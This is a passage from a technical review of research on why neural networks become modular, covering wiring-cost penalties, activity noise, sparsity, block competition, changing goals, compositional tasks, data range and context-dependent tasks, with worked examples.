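Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks almost everywhere, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular. Q still reached 0.35 when they placed the inputs at random, so the result did not depend on the input layout. Networks also became modular when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length. Adding a connection cost produced about as much modularity as the best schedule of changing goals, which were then the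 leading explanation for modularity.

In a control experiment, the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task with no natural parts, and the penalty on wiring still raised Q. A higher Q is therefore partly a by-product of the penalty. The split between left and right is better evidence of a division of work than Q is, although Clune and colleagues did not ablate the two sides to confirm it.

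Later researchers applied wiring costs to networks that learn by gradient descent. *Spatially-embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience* (Achterberg, 2023) describes recurrent networks that learn simple inferences under a limit on communication, with each unit given a position in three-dimensional space. The networks developed modular wiring, and units with similar functions were close together, but individual units still responded to mixtures of variables.

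The placement of units also affects which modules form. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) concludes that placing units in space favours a particular form of modularity. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, networks with the layout of real brain regions first developed a structure that followed the geometry, then partly lost that structure as they learned the task. Some modules in such networks may therefore reflect where the researchers put the units rather than how the task divides.

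### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the idea to ordinary layered networks. They start from a symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties on its weights. Standard training therefore has no reason to put related neurons together. Liu and colleagues gave every neuron a position and made the objective

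error + λ Σ d·|w|

where w is a weight, d is the length of its connection and λ is the strength of the penalty. (A similar term covers the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input.) The length is A times the horizontal distance plus the fixed gap between layers. If A is 2 and the gap is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 costs 0.15 across a tenth of the layer's width and 0.85 across eight tenths. If A is 0, all connections between two layers have the same length, and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty on the total size of the weights.

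Gradient descent can leave a useful neuron stuck in the wrong place, so every few hundred steps the method tests swaps between the most heavily connected neurons and others in the same layer. It keeps a swap if it shortens the wiring.

The clearest results come from formulas. One network had to compute

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

and it split into two separate networks, one for each output. Another had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². In one of its layers only three neurons stayed active, and they carried the three squares. The squares are sub-processes that several outputs share, so here the penalty led to reuse as well as separation. In a comparison on a regression problem, the L1 penalty alone made the network sparse but not modular.

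Parts of a network can be wired separately without doing independent jobs. A network that learned to add two numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59) ended up with three parallel branches, and removing one branch cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The branches probably each supply partial evidence that the network has to add together. Liu and colleagues compare them to majority voting, but a majority of three reliable voters should survive the loss of one.

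The penalty lowered accuracy in classifying handwritten digits only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. It affected precise calculation more, raising the error on two of the three formulas about eightfold and elevenfold, though from very low levels. The method also relies heavily on people looking at wiring diagrams, where weak connections are too thin to see.

The distance penalty can also make a network's wiring match its functional clusters. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, by Liu, Khona and colleagues, notes that the functional clusters in networks like those of Yang and colleagues are not spatially separated. It reports that with the penalty, neurons with similar functions also become neighbours and connect to one another.

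### Why noise can favour separate units

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, use noise instead of distances or swaps. During training, they add noise to each hidden unit, and they add more when the unit is more active. The firing of real neurons also varies more from moment to moment when they fire faster.

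The effect on the error is easy to work out for a network with one hidden layer. Suppose unit i has activity hᵢ and receives random noise ηᵢ, which averages zero. The noise changes output k by wₖᵢηᵢ, where wₖᵢ is the weight from the unit to the output. Squaring this and averaging gives wₖᵢ² times the variance of the noise. Qian and colleagues set that variance to σ²|hᵢ|^α. Because the noise in different units is independent, the contributions simply add up:

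added error = σ² Σ wₖᵢ²|hᵢ|^α

Training reduces the total error, so it also reduces this sum. In effect, it penalizes each unit's activity in proportion to the unit's squared outgoing weights. The exponent α determines how the noise grows with activity. When α is 0, the noise is constant; when it is 1, the noise behaves like Poisson noise (the variance is proportional to the activity); and when it is 2, the noise is multiplicative (a fixed percentage of the activity).

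With constant noise, the activity drops out and leaves σ² Σ wₖᵢ², the standard L2 penalty on the weights. If a network rotates its hidden activity and its outgoing weights undo the rotation, the sum of squares stays the same. The penalty therefore doesn't favor keeping two signals apart over mixing them.

A small example shows how noise that depends on activity changes this. Suppose a network has to pass two independent inputs, a and b, to two outputs. Each input is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the hidden units can't go below zero. The network can give each input its own unit, or it can use the 45-degree rotation described earlier, with (a + b)/√2 in one unit and (a − b)/√2 in the other. Because (a − b)/√2 is sometimes negative, the network has to add 1/√2 to it and subtract the effect at the output.

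| | Separated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | a | (a + b)/√2 |
| Second unit | b | (a − b + 1)/√2 |
| Sum of squared outgoing weights | 2 | 2 |
| Cost with Poisson noise (× σ²) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Cost with multiplicative noise (× σ²) | 2/3 | 7/6 |

The squared outgoing weights add up to 1 for every unit in both codes, so the multiplicative cost is the average squared activity, summed over the units. In the separated code, a² and b² each average 1/3, for a total of 2/3. In the mixed code, (a + b)² and (a − b + 1)² each average 7/6. Each unit's average squared activity is half of that, 7/12, for a total of 7/6.

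The shift accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the second mixed unit would have an average squared activity of only 1/12, and the total would be 7/12 + 1/12, or 2/3 again. A linear network, whose units can be negative, therefore has no reason to separate the inputs. Qian and colleagues found exactly this when they trained a linear network with multiplicative noise. (Their nonlinear networks used a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values to a tenth instead of removing them, so the example fits those only approximately.)

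### Four functions at once

For their main test, Qian and colleagues trained a network with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units, so every input initially affected every unit. They looked for modules by applying spectral clustering to the weights, and found four clusters with Poisson and multiplicative noise but none with constant noise.

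More noise made the clusters clearer but also raised the error on the task, even when the researchers switched the noise off for testing. They therefore replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form, the squared outgoing weights times the squared activity, summed over layers. This penalty also produced four clusters, while the L2 penalty did not. A penalty on activity alone worked too, but it left some units permanently silent. The combined penalty mostly avoids this because it is almost zero for a unit with weak outgoing connections, so the unit can become active again.

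Dropout has a similar effect. Silencing a unit's output h with probability p causes an average squared error of ph², which has the same form as multiplicative noise. Qian and colleagues found that dropout also produced modular wiring. This may help explain why Filan and colleagues saw clearer clusters in networks trained with both dropout and pruning.

Under the same penalty, networks with tanh or sigmoid units (sigmoid output levels off at 0 and 1) were also less modular than those with ReLU-type units. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the flat parts of both functions, where the penalty has little effect on the incoming weights, and to tanh being almost linear near zero. This may also explain why Yang and colleagues' tanh networks formed fewer clusters.

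A harder version of the task required the network to mix two of the four signals, either before or after applying the functions. The network kept the four channels separate except in the first layer when the mixing came first, or the final layer when it came last. The penalty still allowed the network to combine signals, but confined the combining to as few layers as possible.

### How much data the modules need

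A network can't know in advance that the first output ignores the third input. It has to learn this from the examples, by finding pairs of nearby points where the third input changes and the first output doesn't follow. Qian and colleagues estimate the number of examples as follows. Suppose D inputs each range over a length L, and the function is roughly straight within a small cube of side s. To measure the slope in every direction, the network needs about βD points inside such a cube, where β allows for imprecision. A cube contains a fraction (s/L)^D of all the points, so the total required is about

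N = βD(L/s)^D

If L/s is 5 and β is 2, that comes to 100 examples for two inputs, 5,000 for four and more than six million for eight. In the experiments, the number of examples at which modules appeared also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A learner given the division from the start would have D separate one-input problems to solve, and would not need more examples as D grew.

This is a serious limitation for an inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio expect biases to matter most when data are scarce, but this one produces modules only when there are enough data to reveal them. Once modules form, they still help the network tolerate noise. A non-modular network can get the right answer by letting irrelevant inputs in and cancelling their effects, but noise disrupts this cancellation. When Qian and colleagues added multiplicative noise during testing, networks trained with their penalty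 on enough examples to become modular made smaller errors than networks trained with L2.

### Networks that start out modular

To find out what modular wiring is good for once it exists, Qian and colleagues built it in. They trained networks on functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

in which two functions each process one input and a third processes their sum. The modular network had a separate block for each input, followed by shared layers. One comparison network was fully connected. Another had the same narrow middle as the modular one, but both inputs fed into all its early units.

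In one test, the function was a bell-shaped hill centred on zero. The networks trained only on points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign, and were then tested on points where the signs differed. The modular network was about equally accurate on both, while the other two did much worse on the new points. Its blocks had learned the right components for this function, x₁² and x₂², up to a scale and a constant. The result was similar for components made of random waves.

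About 2 or 3 of 20 modular networks failed because they had learned a different function that also fits all the training data. In its simplest form, one block outputs x₁² with the sign of x₁, the other does the same for x₂, and the final layers ignore the sign of the total. If the inputs have the same sign, the squares add up and the answer is correct. If the signs differ, one square is subtracted from the other. At 0.5 and −0.5, the true value is 0.37, but this function gives 1. Modular wiring narrows the set of functions that fit the examples, but sometimes leaves more than one.

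Qian and colleagues also tested whether modules perform the nonlinear computation when the shared layers after them could do it instead. The shared layers did part of it when the modules were only one layer deep, but modules with two or more layers usually did all of it, however many shared layers followed.

These tests are good evidence that the right modules help, but they don't show that noise or the activity penalty produces networks that generalise in this way. The designers chose which input went to which block, as Mittal and colleagues did for their oracle. Qian and colleagues tested the modules that formed during training for robustness to noise, not on unfamiliar regions of the input. They suggest that evolution may have found the brain's modules slowly and passed them on, so that individuals wouldn't need the huge amount of data.

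### Sparse penalties and five arithmetic rules

An L1 penalty should push towards separate parts more than an L2 penalty. Splitting one weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 halves the L2 penalty, from 1 to 0.5, so L2 favors networks that spread their work out. The L1 penalty stays at 1. In the two-input example, the outgoing weights have a total size of 2 in the separated code and 2.83 in the mixed one, so the L1 penalty is also higher for the mixed code.

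*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) compared the two penalties on a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. The network received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with separate output units for each rule. The researchers deleted one weight at a time and recorded how much each output changed. For each rule, they then kept only the most important weights, up to a quarter of those in each layer, and deleted the rest.

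They scored specialisation from the share of a weight's importance that belongs to each rule. If the shares are p₁ to p₅, the score is

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average over its selected weights, with more important weights counting more.

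Without a penalty, the median score for the weights leading into the third hidden layer was 0.277 after training. With an L1 penalty of strength 5 it was 0.883, and doubling the strength did not raise it further. The score was still 0.516 a fifth of the way through training, so much of the increase came after that. The weights into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialised and mostly served several rules. An L2 penalty of the same strength gave lower scores in the deeper layers, and the parts it left for each rule were larger and less accurate.

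The separate output units probably account for some of this pattern. A unit just before the output can serve one rule by keeping only its connections to that rule's outputs, and an L1 penalty encourages this. In the arithmetic network of Csordás and colleagues, both operations shared their outputs, and a language model uses the same outputs for everything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their design fixes the rules and outputs in advance. Their accuracy measure also makes the parts look somewhat better than they are, because it counts correct binary digits, and guessing gets about half of them right.

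These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and of Qian, whose L1 penalties gave sparse networks without clear modules, but some of the disagreement is probably due to different measures. Qian and colleagues looked for clusters in the wiring, and their L1 networks lost so many connections that the method became unstable. Shi and colleagues measured which outputs each weight affects. A weight can serve mainly one rule even if the network's wiring has no clear clusters, so both findings could hold for the same network, but neither team applied the other's measure.

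Shi and colleagues then tried to reassemble the parts. Since a(a + b) = a² + ab, the fifth rule can be built from the others in two ways. In one, the addition part computed a + b, and the multiplication part multiplied the result by a. In the other, the squaring and multiplication parts computed a² and ab, and the addition part added them. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both combinations matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the fifth rule without any retraining.

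So the parts compute their operations well enough for a person to connect them. But the researchers carried the intermediate results between parts themselves, rounding them to binary digits, and nothing shows that the network combines the parts this way. The network had also already learned the fifth rule, so the test did not involve a new task. The penalty seems to make the parts smaller and more selective, but it isn't what makes them reusable, because reassembly also worked without it, though with much larger parts.

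All the evidence so far comes from toy tasks. Clune and colleagues used eight pixels and some logic problems, and Qian and colleagues used functions of a few numbers. Liu and colleagues went as far as handwritten digits, and Shi and colleagues also tried logical rules and pairs of digit images. The transformers that Liu, Shi and their colleagues tested had only two layers. None of these experiments shows that a wiring cost, activity noise or an L1 penalty would divide the work of a language model of practical size among modules.

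### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, make groups of neurons compete for each image, and they tested this method on photographs. They divide a layer of 512 neurons into equal blocks before training, so training determines only what each block does, though in a refined version blocks can also grow at one another's expense. For each image, the block with the strongest total activity stays on and the others are set to zero, so no separate router has to learn which block to use.

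One term in the objective rewards a clear winner among the blocks for each image, and another rewards equal use of the blocks over many images. Both use entropy, which is 0 if one block has the whole share and 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) if four blocks have equal shares. Training minimises the per-image entropy minus the entropy over many images.

| | Entropy for each image | Entropy of overall use | Difference |
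|---|---|---|---|
| Every block shares every image | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| One block wins every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear winners, equal use | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Load balancing alone doesn't distinguish the first row from the third, but this objective does. An arbitrary split of the images would still satisfy it, because neither term uses the image labels.

Rossigneux and Haroun trained small image classifiers on 100 categories from ImageNet, with the second of three fully connected hidden layers divided into four blocks. They measured how much information the winning block gives about an image's category, on a scale from 0 to 1.39. Ordinary networks scored 0.04 and networks with competition between blocks scored 0.65, while accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 57.8%. Similar categories, such as different kinds of dog, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance. Networks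 trained with an earlier method, which penalises weights between predefined groups, scored 0.05, so modular wiring again did not produce specialised functions.

The ablation results are less impressive. Rossigneux and Haroun ablated each block and compared the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the categories that mostly used it with the drop on all the others.

| | Own categories | Other categories | Difference |
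|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the difference was hardly larger than in an ordinary network divided into the same blocks, so only the third layer shows a clear effect of competition on what the network depends on. The choice of block is therefore weaker evidence of specialisation than it first appears, even though it is highly informative about the category in both layers.

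For blocks to work well alone, competition has to switch off the losing ones during training. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept all the blocks on, the blocks still came to favour different categories, but they worked poorly alone because each had come to depend on the others. In single runs, competition lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first fully connected layer but raised it by 0.3 points in the third. Like the shared early weights that Shi and colleagues found, this suggests that early features serve too many purposes to divide without losing accuracy.

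In two standard image models, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, the method improved accuracy or kept it within half a percentage point of the ordinary version's. Both models are small, and Rossigneux and Haroun divided at most three layers of any network, so they have not yet shown that competition can organise a whole network into modules that pass results to one another.

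## Which tasks and training data lead a network to divide its work?

Instead of using penalties, noise or competition to make a network modular, a designer can keep the network and its training objective the same and change the tasks or data. The idea comes from biology, where some researchers suspect that organisms became modular because their environments kept changing. Later work on neural networks suggests that varied tasks can make a network learn the right components, but that other features of the data determine whether each component gets its own units.

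### Goals that keep changing

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested the biological idea in 2005 with simulated evolution. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, and the goal alternated between

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The goals share two sub-goals and differ only in how they join them. They require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal fails half the time on the other. But a circuit with a separate part for each XOR can adapt by changing only the part that joins them. Kashtan and Alon reported that circuits became modular under alternating goals but not under a fixed one. They reported the same for tiny neural networks on an eight-pixel task almost identical to the one that Clune and colleagues later used.

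Alternating between goals that share sub-problems can also make evolution much faster than keeping one constant goal, according to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009). There is some support from nature too, since bacteria from changing environments usually have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones. But changing goals can't explain modularity in the many traits that face steady demands.

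In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to explain why the effect should occur. They called a change of goal modular if a network that solves the old goal can be made to solve the new one by changing the weights in only one module. If that module contains a tenth of the weights, a search confined to it has a tenth as many dimensions, so a modular network should adapt faster.

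A reader pointed out a flaw in this definition. Suppose a network needs only 10% of its weights to do any one task. Then every change of goal counts as modular, because training can change that 10% and leave the idle weights unchanged. Ignoring idle weights would help, but that requires a definition of "idle".

The team also tried to reproduce the neural network experiment, and mostly failed. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection strategy they tried. The replication was not exact, because they used a simpler method to choose which networks to breed and did not try the logic circuits. Clune and colleagues got modular networks by changing goals on the best schedule, so the effect is probably real. But if it disappears after small changes to the set-up, it is a weak candidate for a general cause of modularity.

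The team's own explanation was that alternating between two goals is too predictable. Selection then favours any network that needs few changes for that one switch, and a tangled network might need even fewer than a modular one. They proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same sub-goals, so that no network could become fine-tuned to a particular switch.

### Random goals and gradient descent

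Someone who read this proposal tried it with gradient descent. The network saw two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side and had to output ax + by. In the control runs, a and b were always 1. In the others, they were random whole numbers from −8 to 8, excluding 0, and changed every ten passes through the data. For the last ten of the 100 passes, a and b were both 1, so both sets of networks finished on the same task.

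If a network handles the digits separately, replacing one digit should leave much of its activity unchanged. The experimenter measured how much the activity changed, relative to its overall size. The change averaged 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, over about four runs of each. The lower average with changing goals is slight evidence for the proposal. Once or twice, though, a network with changing goals failed to learn anything. The experimenter also wasn't satisfied with the measure, and nobody has established what value a fully modular network would have.

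There is also a reason to expect only a partial effect. The network had a layer of two units just before its output. If those units carry x and y, the final weights can simply be a and b. But the units could also carry x + y and x − y, because

ax + by = ((a + b)/2)(x + y) + ((a − b)/2)(x − y)

With a = 5 and b = 3, the final weights are 4 and 1. Changing goals therefore force the network to keep both digits available but do not force it to give each digit its own unit.

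In early experiments on the eight-pixel task, the AI Safety Camp team also found signs that modular solutions are more robust to small changes in their weights than non-modular ones. Many researchers suspect that gradient descent tends to end in robust solutions. If so, it would favour modularity somewhat even when the goal is fixed.

### Which sets of tasks reveal their components

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when a set of tasks contains enough information to recover the components behind it. Their learner is a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. A "teacher" hypernetwork creates the tasks. It has M modules, each of which is a full set of weights for a hidden layer, and it makes a task by adding up a few of them:

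W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

where Θₘ is module m and zₘ is the amount of it in the task. With six modules, the amounts (0.6, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0) give a task that uses the first two. A "student" hypernetwork sees inputs and correct outputs for each task, but not the modules or the amounts. It has to learn modules of its own and work out how much of each one a task needs.

Schug and colleagues proved that a student with no errors on the training tasks will also solve every new combination of the modules, provided that three main conditions hold:

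- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The tasks are connected, so that a chain of tasks, each sharing a module with the next, links any two of them.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

The least obvious requirement is that the training tasks be connected. Suppose they combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. A student trained on them has seen every module but can still fail to combine 1 with 6, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two hidden units that count equally towards the output. Module 1 gives them weights p and q, and module 6 gives them r and s, so the combination should be p + r and q + s. The student may have learned modules 4, 5 and 6 with the two units swapped. This makes no difference to tasks within that group, but combining 1 with 6 now gives p + s and q + r, which is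 a different function. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 forces the student to use the same order for all six modules.

When the conditions hold, three randomly chosen tasks for each pair of modules in the chain are enough for the student. A chain of 19 pairs can connect 20 modules, so 57 tasks would be enough, even though there are 190 possible pairs and over a million possible subsets of modules. However, the theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task.

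The third condition rules out students with too much capacity. If a student has as many modules as there are training tasks, it can use one module for each task and never learn what the tasks share. In experiments with a limited number of on-off combinations, students recovered the teacher's modules noticeably less well once they had more than about eight times the teacher's hidden units or twice its modules. A little spare capacity helped, because training got stuck without it. When the amount of each module varied continuously, extra capacity did no visible harm.

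Schug and colleagues then trained hypernetworks on more complex tasks with fewer examples. The hypernetworks solved most new combinations of modules if training had covered every module, whereas two monolithic designs failed even then. But the hypernetworks generalised poorly if each training task used exactly one module, even when the tasks together covered every module, because those tasks are not connected. They also did worse when a new task combined more modules than any training task had.

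In a simulated world, each of an agent's goals combined a maze, a target object, an action and a quadrant. Hypernetworks again did better than monolithic networks on new combinations. Leaving one quadrant out of training hurt the hypernetworks more, which suggests that their advantage came from learning the components of the goals.

The theorem describes a student that has already reached zero error, and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will produce one. Schug and colleagues found that the number of examples needed seems to grow unfavourably with the number of modules. Even a student with zero error recovers the modules only up to a linear mixture. Where the teacher has Θ₁ and Θ₂, the student may have Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂, the same ambiguity as with the two digits. So varied, connected tasks can determine which components a network learns, but not whether it keeps them separate.

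### Which combinations of values occur together

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied what determines whether a network's units are separate or mixed. Their networks had two constraints that also apply to brains. A unit's activity cannot go below zero, and the network must keep its activity and weights as small as possible. ReLU units and a penalty on squared weights impose something similar in ordinary networks.

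Their theorem covers a linear network that must store several variables in its units and recover them exactly. As in the example with activity noise, a unit whose signal would otherwise go negative needs an added constant, and larger constants use more energy. The constant's size depends on how low the signal can go, and therefore on which values of the variables occur together.

Take two variables, s₁ and s₂, that each range from −1 to 1. The network can use the separate units s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. Or it can mix them, with (s₁ + s₂)/√2 in one unit and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 in the other, plus whatever constants those need. The weights cost the same either way. Now compare three datasets:

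- Corners: the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all equally common.
- Correlated corners: the same four points, but the two variables are equal 90% of the time.
- Diamond: the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common.

The table gives the average squared activity, summed over the two units.

| | Correlation | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0 | 4 | 6 |
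| Correlated corners | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 0 | 3 | 2 |

When the data include the corners, s₁ + s₂ can be as low as −2, so the first mixed unit needs a constant of 2/√2, or about 1.41. In the diamond, the sum never goes below −1, so half that constant is enough, which reduces the penalty for mixing. The strong correlation in the second dataset makes no difference, because all four corners still occur. The variables in the diamond are uncorrelated, but they never take extreme values together.

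In general, take each variable with its average subtracted and its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best code then has separate units if and only if

(min Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every possible unit that mixes variables with weights wⱼ. The minimum is over the data, the angle brackets mean an average over the data, and the middle sum covers all pairs of different variables. The first term reflects the constant that the mixed unit needs, and the right-hand side reflects the constants that separate units need. Correlations do appear in the middle term, but they can't reverse the result if every combination of extreme values occurs. Nor does it matter how heavily the network penalises its weights.

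According to the theorem, one example can change the best code. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this: when they deleted a single data point, the network switched from separate to mixed units. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring exact recovery. When they let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare points, so in practice a combination probably affects the code only if it occurs often enough for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra energy.

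The theorem covers only linear networks, but similar patterns appeared in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, a network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With both constraints in place, the network used separate units for the two answers. Removing extreme combinations of the answers from the data caused much more mixing than removing combinations along the diagonal or adding a correlation that kept the extremes. Without the constraints, the network did not separate the answers even when they were independent.

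Recurrent networks that had to produce two waves at once behaved in the same way. They mixed the waves when one had exactly twice the frequency of the other. In that case, cos(2t) is 1 whenever cos(t) is 1 or −1, so two of the four combinations of extreme values never occur. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the networks kept them separate.

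In another experiment, a network tracked its position in a room and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. The network kept separate units for position and reward unless the reward was limited to those two places in every room. Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why two studies of rats disagreed about whether the cells that map an animal's position also respond to rewards. The result also suggests that a modest share of varied training data may be enough to keep two functions separate.

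They also point out that researchers can miss modules that exist. Suppose a network uses separate units to track three objects whose positions are correlated, and a researcher knows about only two of them. The third object's units will seem to respond to a mixture of the other two. Some units that appear mixed may therefore be specialised for something nobody measured.

### Tasks that depend on context

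Dorrell's networks output all their variables at once. In other tasks, such as the add-or-multiply example, a context cue changes what the network should do with the same input. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, give the example of a shopper who should choose a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one to eat later in the week.

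They trained networks with one hidden layer on tasks of this kind. The input had three features that mattered for the decision, two that indicated the context and four that were irrelevant. Each task divided the inputs into two categories, with a different randomly chosen dividing line in each context. They varied the number of tasks from 1 to 20 and the way the input presented its features. At one extreme, each feature had its own dimension, so the input was low-dimensional. At the other, the features were already mixed and each dimension stood for one particular combination of values, such as "ripe, large and for later".

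| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension per feature | Separate units for each context | Separate units for each context |
| Features already mixed | No division by context | Separate subspaces but shared units |

The low-dimensional input leads to modules because the network cannot solve the task without them, or without something similar. Let r be 1 for a ripe banana and 0 for an unripe one, and let c be 0 for now and 1 for later. The shopper should take the banana when exactly one of r and c is 1, which is the XOR function again. No weighted sum of r and c can separate the bananas to take from those to leave. Two ReLU units can do it:

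u₁ = max(0, r − c) and u₂ = max(0, c − r)

Suppose a shopper should buy ripe fruit to eat now and unripe fruit to eat later. A network can learn this with one hidden unit for "ripe and for now" and another for "unripe and for later". The first outputs zero when the shopper is buying for later, the second outputs zero when the shopper is buying for now, and their sum is the right answer. If the input already has a dimension for each of these combinations, the network only has to add them and doesn't need to divide its hidden units by context.

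The two units in this example divide the bananas by ripeness as well as by context, since u₁ responds only to ripe ones and u₂ only to unripe ones. With a single task, both descriptions fit. If the network must also pick out large bananas for now and small ones for later, dividing by ripeness doesn't help, because this second task is still an XOR of size and context among the ripe bananas alone. Dividing by context works for both tasks. Each further task tends to rule out more of the other ways to divide the work, and Johnston and Fusi found that in networks with low-dimensional inputs, the subspaces used for the two contexts became more distinct as the number of tasks grew.

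They explain the mixed inputs differently. A network tends to discard dimensions it does not need, and what remains resembles the structure of the required outputs. With many tasks, the outputs differ systematically between contexts, so each context gets its own subspace.

Between the two extremes, the separate units disappeared at a critical degree of mixing. Johnston and Fusi think this happens because a partly mixed input can support both solutions, and a small early lead in learning speed lets one of them take over. In their theory, modules form when the network learns faster from the unmixed part of the input. In a later version of the work, *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) still conclude that modules of neurons appear only when the input is low-dimensional, but they state this for complex behaviour in general, with context-dependent tasks as one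 example.

### Where the studies disagree

Johnston and Fusi got modules from the tasks and the input alone, while Dorrell and colleagues also needed their constraints. The arithmetic networks of Shi and colleagues learned five different rules but were only weakly specialised until an L1 penalty made them sparse. The kind of task probably explains much of this difference. The arithmetic networks computed all five answers at once, and neither they nor Dorrell's networks had a context cue that changed what the input meant. Mixed units can handle such tasks well, so training doesn't favour separating them unless a constraint or penalty discourages mixing. When there is a context cue, some kind of division helps the network get the answer right. The add-or-multiply network of Csordás and colleagues had such a cue and developed partly separate weights without any penalty.

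The studies also define modules differently. Johnston and Fusi look for units that serve one context, while Dorrell and colleagues look for units that encode one variable. A group of units that is active only when the shopper is buying for later may still mix ripeness with size, so a network can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

Results on correlated data conflict more directly. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation disappeared when their two digits were often the same. Dorrell's theorem suggests that correlation alone should not matter as long as every combination of digits sometimes occurs. But Béna and Goodman's networks had different constraints, and their measures may also contribute to the disagreement. If two digits usually match, a probe can often predict the second from a module that handles only the first, so the module will seem to encode both. Dorrell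 and colleagues' measure corrects for this by counting only what a unit reveals about one variable when the others are already known. Applying that measure to Béna and Goodman's networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

Tasks alone can't explain why a network divides its work. Saha and colleagues trained softplus and tanh networks on the same eleven tasks, and only the softplus networks used separate units. Dorrell's argument partly explains this. Tanh activity can be negative, so a unit that mixes variables needs no extra constant, and the network saves nothing by separating them. But Yang and colleagues found few clusters even when they cut tanh off below zero, so something else about the activation function must matter too, perhaps the flat region that Qian and colleagues identified.

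The implications for large language models are also unclear. Each layer after the first receives features that earlier layers have mixed, and the model must do many tasks. On Johnston and Fusi's account, these conditions should produce separate subspaces more than separate neurons. Consistent with this, Saha and colleagues could separate syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL with a linear map but not by regrouping units. Han and colleagues, however, found partly separate neurons for language and reasoning in much larger models. They studied abilities instead of kinds of information and looked only at the hidden units of the MLPs, so both results could be right. To test the role of training data directly, researchers would have to train language models on text that differs in how often it combines two abilities, then compare how much the neurons for those abilities overlap.

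## How can cognitive flexibility be built into a network?

A network that keeps addition and multiplication separate still needs a way to choose between them. In the add-or-multiply example, the designer provides both the gate and the cue that sets it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have built networks that show how a context signal can favour one computation over another, how a network can learn what the signal should represent, and how it can change the signal without a cue.

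### A context signal that favours one pathway

In the Stroop task, people see colour words printed in coloured ink. They read "GREEN" as fast in red ink as in any other colour. But they take longer to name the ink colour than they do for a row of red Xs, because the word interferes.

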